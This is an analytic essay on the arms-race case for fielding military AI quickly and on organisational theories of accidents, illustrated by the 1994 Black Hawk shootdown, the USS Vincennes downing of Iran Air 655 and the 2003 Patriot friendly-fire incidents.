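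For most AI weapons, being first does not decide the rivalry between states. A country that fields a tank-hunting drone six months after its rival has usually lost only those six months. In peacetime, this weakens the reason to cut corners. During a war, a six-month delay can mean thousands of casualties, so the case for speed is much stronger. Superintelligence is different from most AI weapons because it might give its first owner a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, partly because it would raise the risk of a great-power war.

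### Three objections to the case for speed

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre disputes that there is an AI arms race. Under a common definition, an arms race means rivals' military spending grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. That figure is now old, and a definition based on spending may miss competition in cheap software.

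Scharre's more durable point is that states face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. Talk of a race can push rivals to skip tests. Against this, Scharre quotes Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. Scharre has no complete answer and accepts that the United States should compete. Even so, a rival's faulty weapon is a weak reason to field another.

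Scharre also gives evidence against the idea that use is a good way to find faults. The V-22 aircraft takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect called vortex ring state. In April 2000, this effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Use did reveal the fault, but more testing might have prevented the deaths. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Skipping steps also doesn't necessarily make a programme fast. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet it still took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment.

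Supporters of faster fielding can fairly argue that software is easier to fix than an aircraft, and that no test range reproduces an enemy who adapts. This supports fielding a few weapons early under close supervision, with someone recording the errors, but only weakly supports fielding thousands with the same untested software.

Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denies that superiority is the same as security, because deterrence can't discourage accidents. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he writes that new technologies almost always spread soon after their invention, often to countries with lower safety standards. If so, American speed is part of the reason rivals will field these weapons. Danzig doesn't expect human supervision to help much either. In Breaking Defense's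 *Why a human in the loop can't control AI* (2018), he warns that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late, so designers need to build in safeguards from the start.

An obvious objection to American restraint is that it would not stop other countries' accidents, and that losing a war could be far worse than any of them. Danzig's proposals allow for this. They include planning for accidents, designing systems that fail less harmfully and working with opponents on shared controls, none of which requires the United States to stop competing. Danzig also concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, so it is hard to show whether they outweigh the danger of falling behind.

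*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that a state may weaken itself by lowering its safety thresholds. A targeting system that makes frequent mistakes wastes missions, and a commercial model inside a military system gives enemies new ways to tamper with it. The paper objects to replacing tests for a particular military use with general AI benchmarks, which can't show that a system is fit for that use. It cites Chauncey Starr as a counter-example. Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods during the nuclear arms race for setting acceptable levels of risk. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

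Khlaaf and Myers West are right that reliability is part of military strength, but the Cold War is a weaker precedent than they suggest. Starr's limit applied to power stations, and the 1990 congressional panel found that the weapons programmes had put yield, payload and range ahead of safety. Khlaaf and Myers West also don't compare the losses from faulty weapons with those from having no weapon. An army under attack might reasonably choose a system that fails one time in ten over having none. Their argument is strongest where a fault exposes the state to attack or sends missiles at the wrong target, because low standards then harm the state in the same war it hoped to win.

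### Rivals' progress, or beliefs about it?

Historical evidence suggests that states often arm in response to what they believe their rivals have built rather than what those rivals have actually built, which weakens the case that rivalry justifies haste. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1961, when the Americans learned that they had been wrong, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States nevertheless went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965, so correcting the belief did not stop the build-up.

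South Africa is the reverse case. It secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, but no race followed because its rivals did not know how far it had got. In these two cases, rivals' beliefs about a state's progress had more effect than the progress itself.

Other cases are more mixed. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a real and very public achievement, and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite programme. A separate Army programme launched the first American satellite about four months after Sputnik. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American effort to build one, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The Americans carried out their first nuclear test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, though they were still at war with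 Japan. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose most of these examples to illustrate their model, so they don't show how often states misjudge each other.

For AI weapons, the public evidence is thinner. In the part of the speech about adversaries moving fast, Hegseth named no foreign weapon. He opened the speech with an attack on Pentagon bureaucracy, then revealed that he had taken it almost word for word from a speech Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave on 10 September 2001. The complaint may have been right both times, but it is hard to read as a response to anything a rival had recently built.

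## Why do organisations give up safety without deciding to?

In the race models, each competitor picks a safety level and knows what it is giving up. Armies and companies seldom work that way. Staff officers, engineers and pilots make small decisions for their own reasons, and these can make a weapon more dangerous even though nobody wanted that. Economists, engineers and sociologists have offered several explanations of how this happens, many of them based on disasters outside war.

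### Rewarding what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides time between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and writing, which the tests hardly measure. In 1989, one South Carolina teacher gave students the test answers, to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

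A programme manager can face the same choice. Suppose the manager works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. Each hour spent delivering a drone is worth 1 point to the Army. The manager can also do safety work, looking for objects that the software confuses with tanks. The first 10 hours of this each week are worth 3 points each, and further hours are worth nothing. The manager is therefore willing to do 10 hours of safety work and 30 of delivery work, for a total of 60 points.

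The Army then offers a bonus for delivery work, large enough to make the manager work 50 hours. Every hour of safety work now costs the manager part of the bonus, so all 50 hours go into delivery and the total falls to 50 points. The manager is working harder, and the only number the Army can see has risen from 30 to 50. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the Army would have gained if each of the ten safety hours had been worth less than 2 points.

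Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and both kinds of work draw on the same hours, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus at all. More generally, when the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best bonus for it has the same sign as:

**B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂**

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder it gets to add unmeasured work as measured work increases, and C₂₂ is how much harder it gets as unmeasured work increases. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, or even negative. If one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for measured work encourages both. For example, a good recording of every test flight helps engineers find both the faults that delay delivery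 and those that make the drone target tractors. A delivery bonus does less harm in a programme that works this way.

Another remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to someone else. This is a good argument for separate safety and testing offices, but the model doesn't cover what happens when someone with a deadline to meet outranks the person raising doubts. It also assumes the employer wants the unmeasured work done. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the pressure came from the company itself. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX airliner. The airliner's version had important differences that its pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

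### Small steps towards an accident

Safety can erode without bonuses. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which draws on decades of research on industrial risk at a Danish laboratory, describes work as a space with three edges. Past the first edge the organisation goes broke, past the second its staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third the system fails. Managers try to stay away from the first edge and workers from the second, which moves both towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and those that save money or effort tend to last.

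The third edge is hard to see because dangerous systems usually have several layers of protection. Someone who skips a check sees nothing go wrong, since the other layers still work. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, a shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucking companies had overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry's operators had carried too many passengers and rushed the crew. Each was trying to save money in its own work, and none could see how all these choices combined.

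Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin. Safety campaigns counteract this only while the pressure lasts, though a few programmes, such as the US Navy's for submarines, have kept it up for decades. Rasmussen preferred to show workers where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise near it. That is harder with an AI weapon, because a software update or a move from desert to farmland can shift the limit without anyone noticing.

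Rasmussen built this model largely from accidents, in which someone had already crossed the limit of safe operation. Companies that cut costs for 20 years without a disaster don't appear in the evidence, so we can't use the model to estimate how fast organisations drift towards that limit or how often they stop.

Sometimes people see the danger clearly and still carry on. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers at a contractor warned that cold could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Engineers analysed the damage and tried fixes, the shuttles kept returning, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the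 Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she denies that anyone was playing Russian roulette and describes "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers and managers sincerely believed it was safe to fly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that schedule pressure made that belief harder to challenge, because people who urged caution now had to prove a launch was unsafe.

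The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A general whose drones have flown 24 missions without hitting a tractor has similarly weak evidence that they are safe.

If Vaughan's theory is right, auditors could find that everyone completed every review and still miss the problem. Barkett and colleagues apply the theory to AI companies, and cite a review of 33 studies that found similar pressures in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. They accept that their case studies show how the process works, but not how often it ends in disaster.

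### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. It is the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War, according to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*. The weather was clear, and controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane were in contact with both flights. The crews had no AI to help them tell friend from foe, a job that armed forces now give to software.

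The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone to protect Iraqi Kurds. Their orders required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the Black Hawk helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The Black Hawks had entered about an hour before the F-15s.

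The helicopters were also using the radio frequency and identification code for flights outside the zone. The operation's commander later testified that a briefing had presented the frequency as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios. The fighters had orders to switch to an ordinary radio mode for several types of aircraft with older radios, but Black Hawks were not on the list. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the accident.

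When the lead F-15 pilot picked up the helicopters on radar, an electronic query for a friendly code failed. The AWACS controllers first reported nothing at that position and then confirmed a contact, without mentioning that it might be friendly. Each pilot made one visual pass, too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds, a Russian-made type. Extra fuel tanks made the Black Hawks look more like Hinds, and the pilots had trained on pictures without the tanks. When asked to confirm, the wingman replied "tally two", which meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and both fired.

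Investigators identified more than 130 mistakes. Military commands investigated 14 officers, and the only court-martial ended in an acquittal. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, blames "practical drift", the gradual separation of what people do from what the written procedures require. Each group adapts the organisation's rules to suit its own work. The groups can do this safely for years, until one of them has to rely on another following the original rule. At NASA, engineers and managers shared a standard as it slipped, whereas the Army and the Air Force over Iraq had different working practices and each knew too little about the other's.

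Practical drift explains fairly well why the helicopters looked out of place, but less well why the pilots were in such a hurry. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reports that officials said rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had become unusually intense, and that one suggested it may have led to a rush to shoot. F-16s were due in the zone soon, and if the F-15 pilots had waited, the F-16 pilots might have got the credit for shooting down an enemy aircraft. The helicopters posed no threat to the fighters, so a second pass would have carried almost no risk. The F-15 pilots also failed to report the unknown aircraft to the command officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an interception.

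The evidence about motives is weak. The pilots testified while under investigation for negligent homicide, and the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on the cockpit tape. The officials who spoke of rivalry belonged to a command whose own guidance the accident board had criticised. A wrong code also doesn't fully explain the failed queries. An Air Force analysis concluded that some of them should have brought a reply whatever code the helicopters were using, and nobody has explained why they didn't.

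### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

Snook concluded that the shootdown was a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation. The two terms come from schools of thought that disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts technologies by two properties. Interactions are complex if parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned, and coupling is tight if one failure spreads before people can step in. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

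A Patriot battery in automatic mode has both properties. Software that only ranks targets is more loosely coupled, because staff can stop and check a suggestion before anyone fires. But if commanders demand many more targets a day, staff lose the time to do this, and the coupling becomes tighter without any change to the software.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the high-reliability school. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, constant crew training, and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. Sagan notes, in a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), that this doesn't require people to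 be perfectly rational, because a well-designed organisation can make up for individuals' errors.

Backups are one of the main points of dispute. If two people check a target independently and each misses one error in 100, together they miss only one in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as the same incomplete flight list, also misleads both of them one time in 1,000, about 11 times as many errors get through. Over Iraq, the wingman and the AWACS controllers were supposed to check the lead pilot, but neither told him that the identification was in doubt.

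Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested the two schools against the record of American nuclear forces, using declassified archives. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war by mistake. Sagan found previously unknown near-accidents, including some from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also examined the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland. The bomber's crew was watching the base's missile-warning radar as a backup, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If the plane had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had gone off, commanders might have lost contact with the base just as they would expect to in an attack.

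Sagan also added politics to Perrow's theory, arguing that organisations have conflicting objectives and that groups within them protect their own interests. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on the same research, treats these interests as a constraint on learning from accidents and near-accidents. A unit that reports a near-accident may attract blame or new restrictions, so it has a reason to keep quiet or explain the event away. The armed services' resistance to nuclear locks fits this pattern. In *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan blames "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetent organisations.

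La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that Sagan had misstated their position. They said they had studied how some organisations achieve excellent safety records, and had not claimed that good design could prevent every accident. Sagan's near-accidents could also be evidence that safeguards work, since in each case something stopped the disaster. Neither school is easy to refute, because a follower of Perrow can say that the accident hasn't happened yet, and a follower of La Porte can say after a disaster that the organisation wasn't a reliable one.

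In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider the high-reliability findings to be of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. That seems right for many AI weapons. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same landings every day, while an army may use a new targeting model for the first time against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Sagan's point about interests is easier to test than either school's general claim, because investigators can check who knew about a near-accident and whether they reported it.

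### Are armed forces reckless or conservative?

Companies that release a dangerous product too early can face lawsuits and lose customers. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces escape most of these restraints. He is responding to the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known supporters of that view, already treat military AI as an exception.

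The first of Sullivan's three reasons is that rivalry rewards early use of AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose resources.

Other people also bear much of the consequences of an organisation's mistakes. Taxpayers pay for weapons that fail, and civilians suffer when weapons hit the wrong target. Sullivan adds that civilian deaths can rise even if every target is lawful. Military lawyers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time and don't add up the total. Software that finds more lawful targets therefore increases the total harm that the law allows.

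Finally, secrecy hides errors. Classification keeps strike data from outsiders, and there may be nobody who can establish what a bomb hit, whereas a judge will notice if a chatbot invents a court case. Analysts and commanders also have reasons to record a doubtful strike as a success. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

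Sullivan's argument about costs is too broad. Crews, like the passengers in the armoured trucks, will complain about faults that endanger them, so the argument applies best to errors that harm foreign civilians.

Armed forces also have a long history of resisting new technology. Around 1900, the US Navy's ordnance bureau dismissed reports of a much more accurate way to aim guns at sea, and a junior officer, William Sims, eventually appealed to President Theodore Roosevelt. More recently, the Marine Corps refused armoured trucks. The Pentagon's threat to take resources from exercises without AI suggests that its leaders expected some units to be slow to adopt it.

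*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives another reason to expect slow adoption. Commercial AI depends on plentiful data and stable rules, and war offers little of either. The article cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme and argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war. The article's suggestion that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away now looks dated, since the US military reportedly used a frontier AI model at the start of operations against Iran in February 2026. Parnas's objection still holds, but it hasn't stopped armed forces from using AI.

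Sullivan's argument and military conservatism are compatible if armed forces are protecting their existing missions and status. They would then adopt AI quickly where it helps them do more of what they already do, such as finding targets, and slowly where it threatens a valued job, such as flying fighters. Conservatism wouldn't necessarily make them safer. For example, the Air Force and Navy were being conservative when they kept locks off their nuclear weapons.

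### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true of the same accident, and none deals in detail with how engineers write a weapon's software, the subject of a theory by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Hindsight makes all of them look stronger than they are, because investigators who search hard enough will almost always find a broken rule or an ignored warning. The best test would compare units that took the same shortcuts with and without an accident, but armed forces rarely publish the records needed to do this. Accident reports can still help, because the explanations predict different things:

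| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for measured work | Safety work shrinks after leaders start rewarding speed or output | Safety work holds up even though only output earns rewards |
| Drift towards the edge | Several departments made small savings that seemed harmless separately | One official knowingly accepted the whole risk |
| Normalisation of deviance | Experts had seen earlier warnings and formally accepted them | The accident was the first sign of the fault |
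| Practical drift | Groups had their own versions of a rule and didn't know about each other's | All the groups followed the written rule |
| Normal accidents | Parts interacted in unplanned ways, too fast for careful staff to respond | Staff understood a simple fault and had time to stop it |
| High reliability | Well-run units have fewer accidents than others doing the same work | Well-run and badly run units have similar records |
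| Conflicting interests | Groups hid or played down near-accidents that would have cost them something | Groups reported near-accidents even at their own expense |
| Weak outside restraints | Errors last longest where outsiders are the victims and records are secret | Engineers fix faults that harm foreign civilians as fast as those that harm crews |

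## How did competing goals contribute to the Aegis and Patriot shootdowns?

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. Investigators and engineers have left unusually full records of these accidents with automated weapons. In both cases, the people who bought, built and used the weapon had goals besides safety, and some had known about its weaknesses for years.

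### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many ships and aircraft at once and matches weapons to targets. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to judge that themselves. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared. The airliner headed towards the ship, and within about seven minutes of takeoff the Vincennes had fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

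The crew had reasons to expect an attack. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault over the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and another American ship had warned one away the day before. After an attack on the frigate USS Stark, the Navy had also told commanders they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

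Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up an identification signal that Iranian F-14s used, but the airliner was not sending it. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield, where it may have detected another aircraft. The equipment followed a moving target only if someone adjusted it by hand. One officer suggested the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. The airliner didn't answer the ship's radio warnings.

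The sensors correctly showed the plane climbing, and the captain, Will Rogers, received accurate altitude reports until it was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then began to report that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others believed the same. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

The official investigators never worked out why the crew thought the plane was descending. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, discusses several possible explanations, including a confusion over track numbers, the labels that Aegis gives to aircraft. The computer may have switched the airliner from number 4474 to one that a nearby ship, USS Sides, had entered for it. Number 4474 then went to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked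 about 4474 would have got the altitude of the landing plane, and Aegis had no alert for the switch.

The crew may instead have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as a shrinking altitude. The Navy and Congress favoured another explanation, that the crew saw what they expected to see. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the crew of the Sides judged the plane non-hostile seconds before the launch. If so, the evidence was good enough for a correct decision, at least on a ship that was not in a gun battle.

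### The indicator and the sea trials

In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, asked for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Without the display, operators had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the change in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe told Ding in 2023 that the argument over the display ended with him screaming at his boss.

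RCA's managers had some good arguments against adding an indicator. The display had little room, more information could overload the crew, and the shape of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one, but the Navy had little opportunity to ask. RCA sent out a requirements document for review, and the Navy's representatives then met with RCA once, for a few hours. They were senior officers from the project office who, Jaffe says, had never operated such a system in earnest.

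Less than seven weeks after the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. This was close to what Jaffe had wanted. But Crowe doubted that the altitude reports had been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked, and this one was flying toward the ship and hadn't answered radio warnings.

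Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His argument about the captain's decision is still serious. Rogers thought he could lose his ship if he held fire against a real attacker, so firing looked worthwhile even at a lower probability that the plane was hostile, and he was running out of time to check again. With Jaffe's indicator, the crew would probably have known that the plane was climbing, but Rogers might still have fired.

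The Navy had also learned too little from its trials. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) came out three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews in March, so they could not have been relying on hindsight. RCA's test site was on land in New Jersey, where nobody could fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one that went to sea. Ding adds that threats in the trials came only from a predictable area, and that crews could guess when one was coming because other aircraft left the range first. Crews that guessed correctly got no practice in deciding whether an aircraft was attacking.

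These shortcuts were common. In testimony that September on six weapons, GAO said the Pentagon often changed test plans after approving them, in ways that made the tests less realistic and favoured the weapon. In another review, GAO had warned that Aegis and Patriot would both go into service before anyone had fully demonstrated them in realistic combat conditions. According to a 1992 Newsweek investigation, which Ding quotes, the Navy feared that Congress would stop funding Aegis if the trials went badly. That claim rests on journalists' reporting, but it would explain why the Navy accepted such easy trials.

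| Who | What they wanted | Conflict with safety | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy programme officials | Successful trials, so that Congress kept paying | Easy trials gave crews no practice with doubtful targets | GAO had warned that Aegis would deploy without full, realistic testing |
| RCA's managers | An uncluttered display that met the contract | Partial: clutter causes mistakes too, but operators had to work out for themselves whether a plane was climbing | Jaffe had asked for an indicator in the mid-1970s |
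| Senior commanders | Ships that would not wait for the first shot | Crews needed less evidence before firing | Airliners used the same airfield and airspace as fighters |
| Captain and crew | To survive an air attack during a gun battle | Checking took time they thought they didn't have | One officer had suggested a commercial flight |

### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for automatic firing had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost any risk of a mistaken shot would have been worth taking, but Patriot operates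 at much lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

The Army initially told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched it on. The Army considered the result a triumph, but Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, found good evidence for only two to four hits in 44 attempts, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in Patriot made it complacent. His 1992 paper warning against relying on automatic mode had no effect, and the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

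Patriot was known to target friendly aircraft. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of the problem in tests from the early 1990s, and it recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a battery would have shot down four F-16s flying together if its missiles had been real. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that hitting a target had come first, and that preventing friendly fire had not received the same money or priority.

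*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the weapon to its crews, explains why the warnings had little effect. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. When tests showed that operators were struggling, officials tended to call it a training problem to fix later, and mostly didn't fix it. Crews heard little about the errors, and the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

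During Patriot's design, the goal of hitting missiles competed with friend-or-foe identification for funding but did not otherwise conflict with safety, since a better interceptor did not in itself make Patriot more likely to attack a friendly jet. In the field, the goal did conflict with safety because crews pursued it by checking targets less.

### Three friendly aircraft in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Tornado met the criteria for this classification, which were very broad because they covered every anti-radiation missile available worldwide.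 The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Several other things went wrong. The battery sent the jet an encrypted query and got no answer because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and had poor information about other aircraft in the air. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

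According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, which would barely allow a second look. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that aircraft normally launch anti-radiation missiles and that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The track was therefore very unlikely to be a real missile, even before anyone looked at the radar, although a crew on the third day of the war could not be sure of that.

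A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired first, disabling it without injuring anyone.

By then some commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker looked for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

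The standby arrangement stopped the computer from firing by itself, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not called off the attack after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed the recommendation to hindsight.

CBS News counts these three encounters among 12 Patriot engagements in the war. That total includes the F-16, even though no Patriot fired at it. Hawley counts only launches by American units, which gives two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%.

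After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly jets, and there happened to be no more missiles to stop. But Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission.

### What the reviews of Patriot found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the missiles caused damage. Criticism of automatic mode should account for this result.

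But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. A system that treated 99.99% of sorties correctly would still have shot down about four aircraft. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

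The encrypted friend-or-foe system had also performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix it. This may be because nobody in particular was responsible for fixing it. The system had to work between Patriot and the aircraft of several services and countries, and Patriot's managers could meet their own cost and schedule targets without fixing it.

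The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, like Hawley, describe crews who had learned to trust the software. Their support matters because Hawley had predicted trouble and could have fitted the evidence to his warning. His account of a later test is also hard to explain as hindsight. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to fix the problems of 2003, and crews still shot down friendly aircraft in simulation far too often. The formal request to release the software mostly ignored these human errors and said that all was well.

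After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each shot, and taught crews to question the computer's output. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that units could also buy more training equipment, but that the Army did little to change how it taught. Its personnel system still moved soldiers on before they became experts. Rotating staff is a reasonable goal for a large organisation, but it conflicts with safety if a job takes years to learn.

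| Who | What they wanted | Conflict with safety | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army air-defence leaders | To stop ballistic missiles | They taught crews to fire early and trust the computer | Hawley had warned them in 1992, and batteries had targeted friendly jets in exercises |
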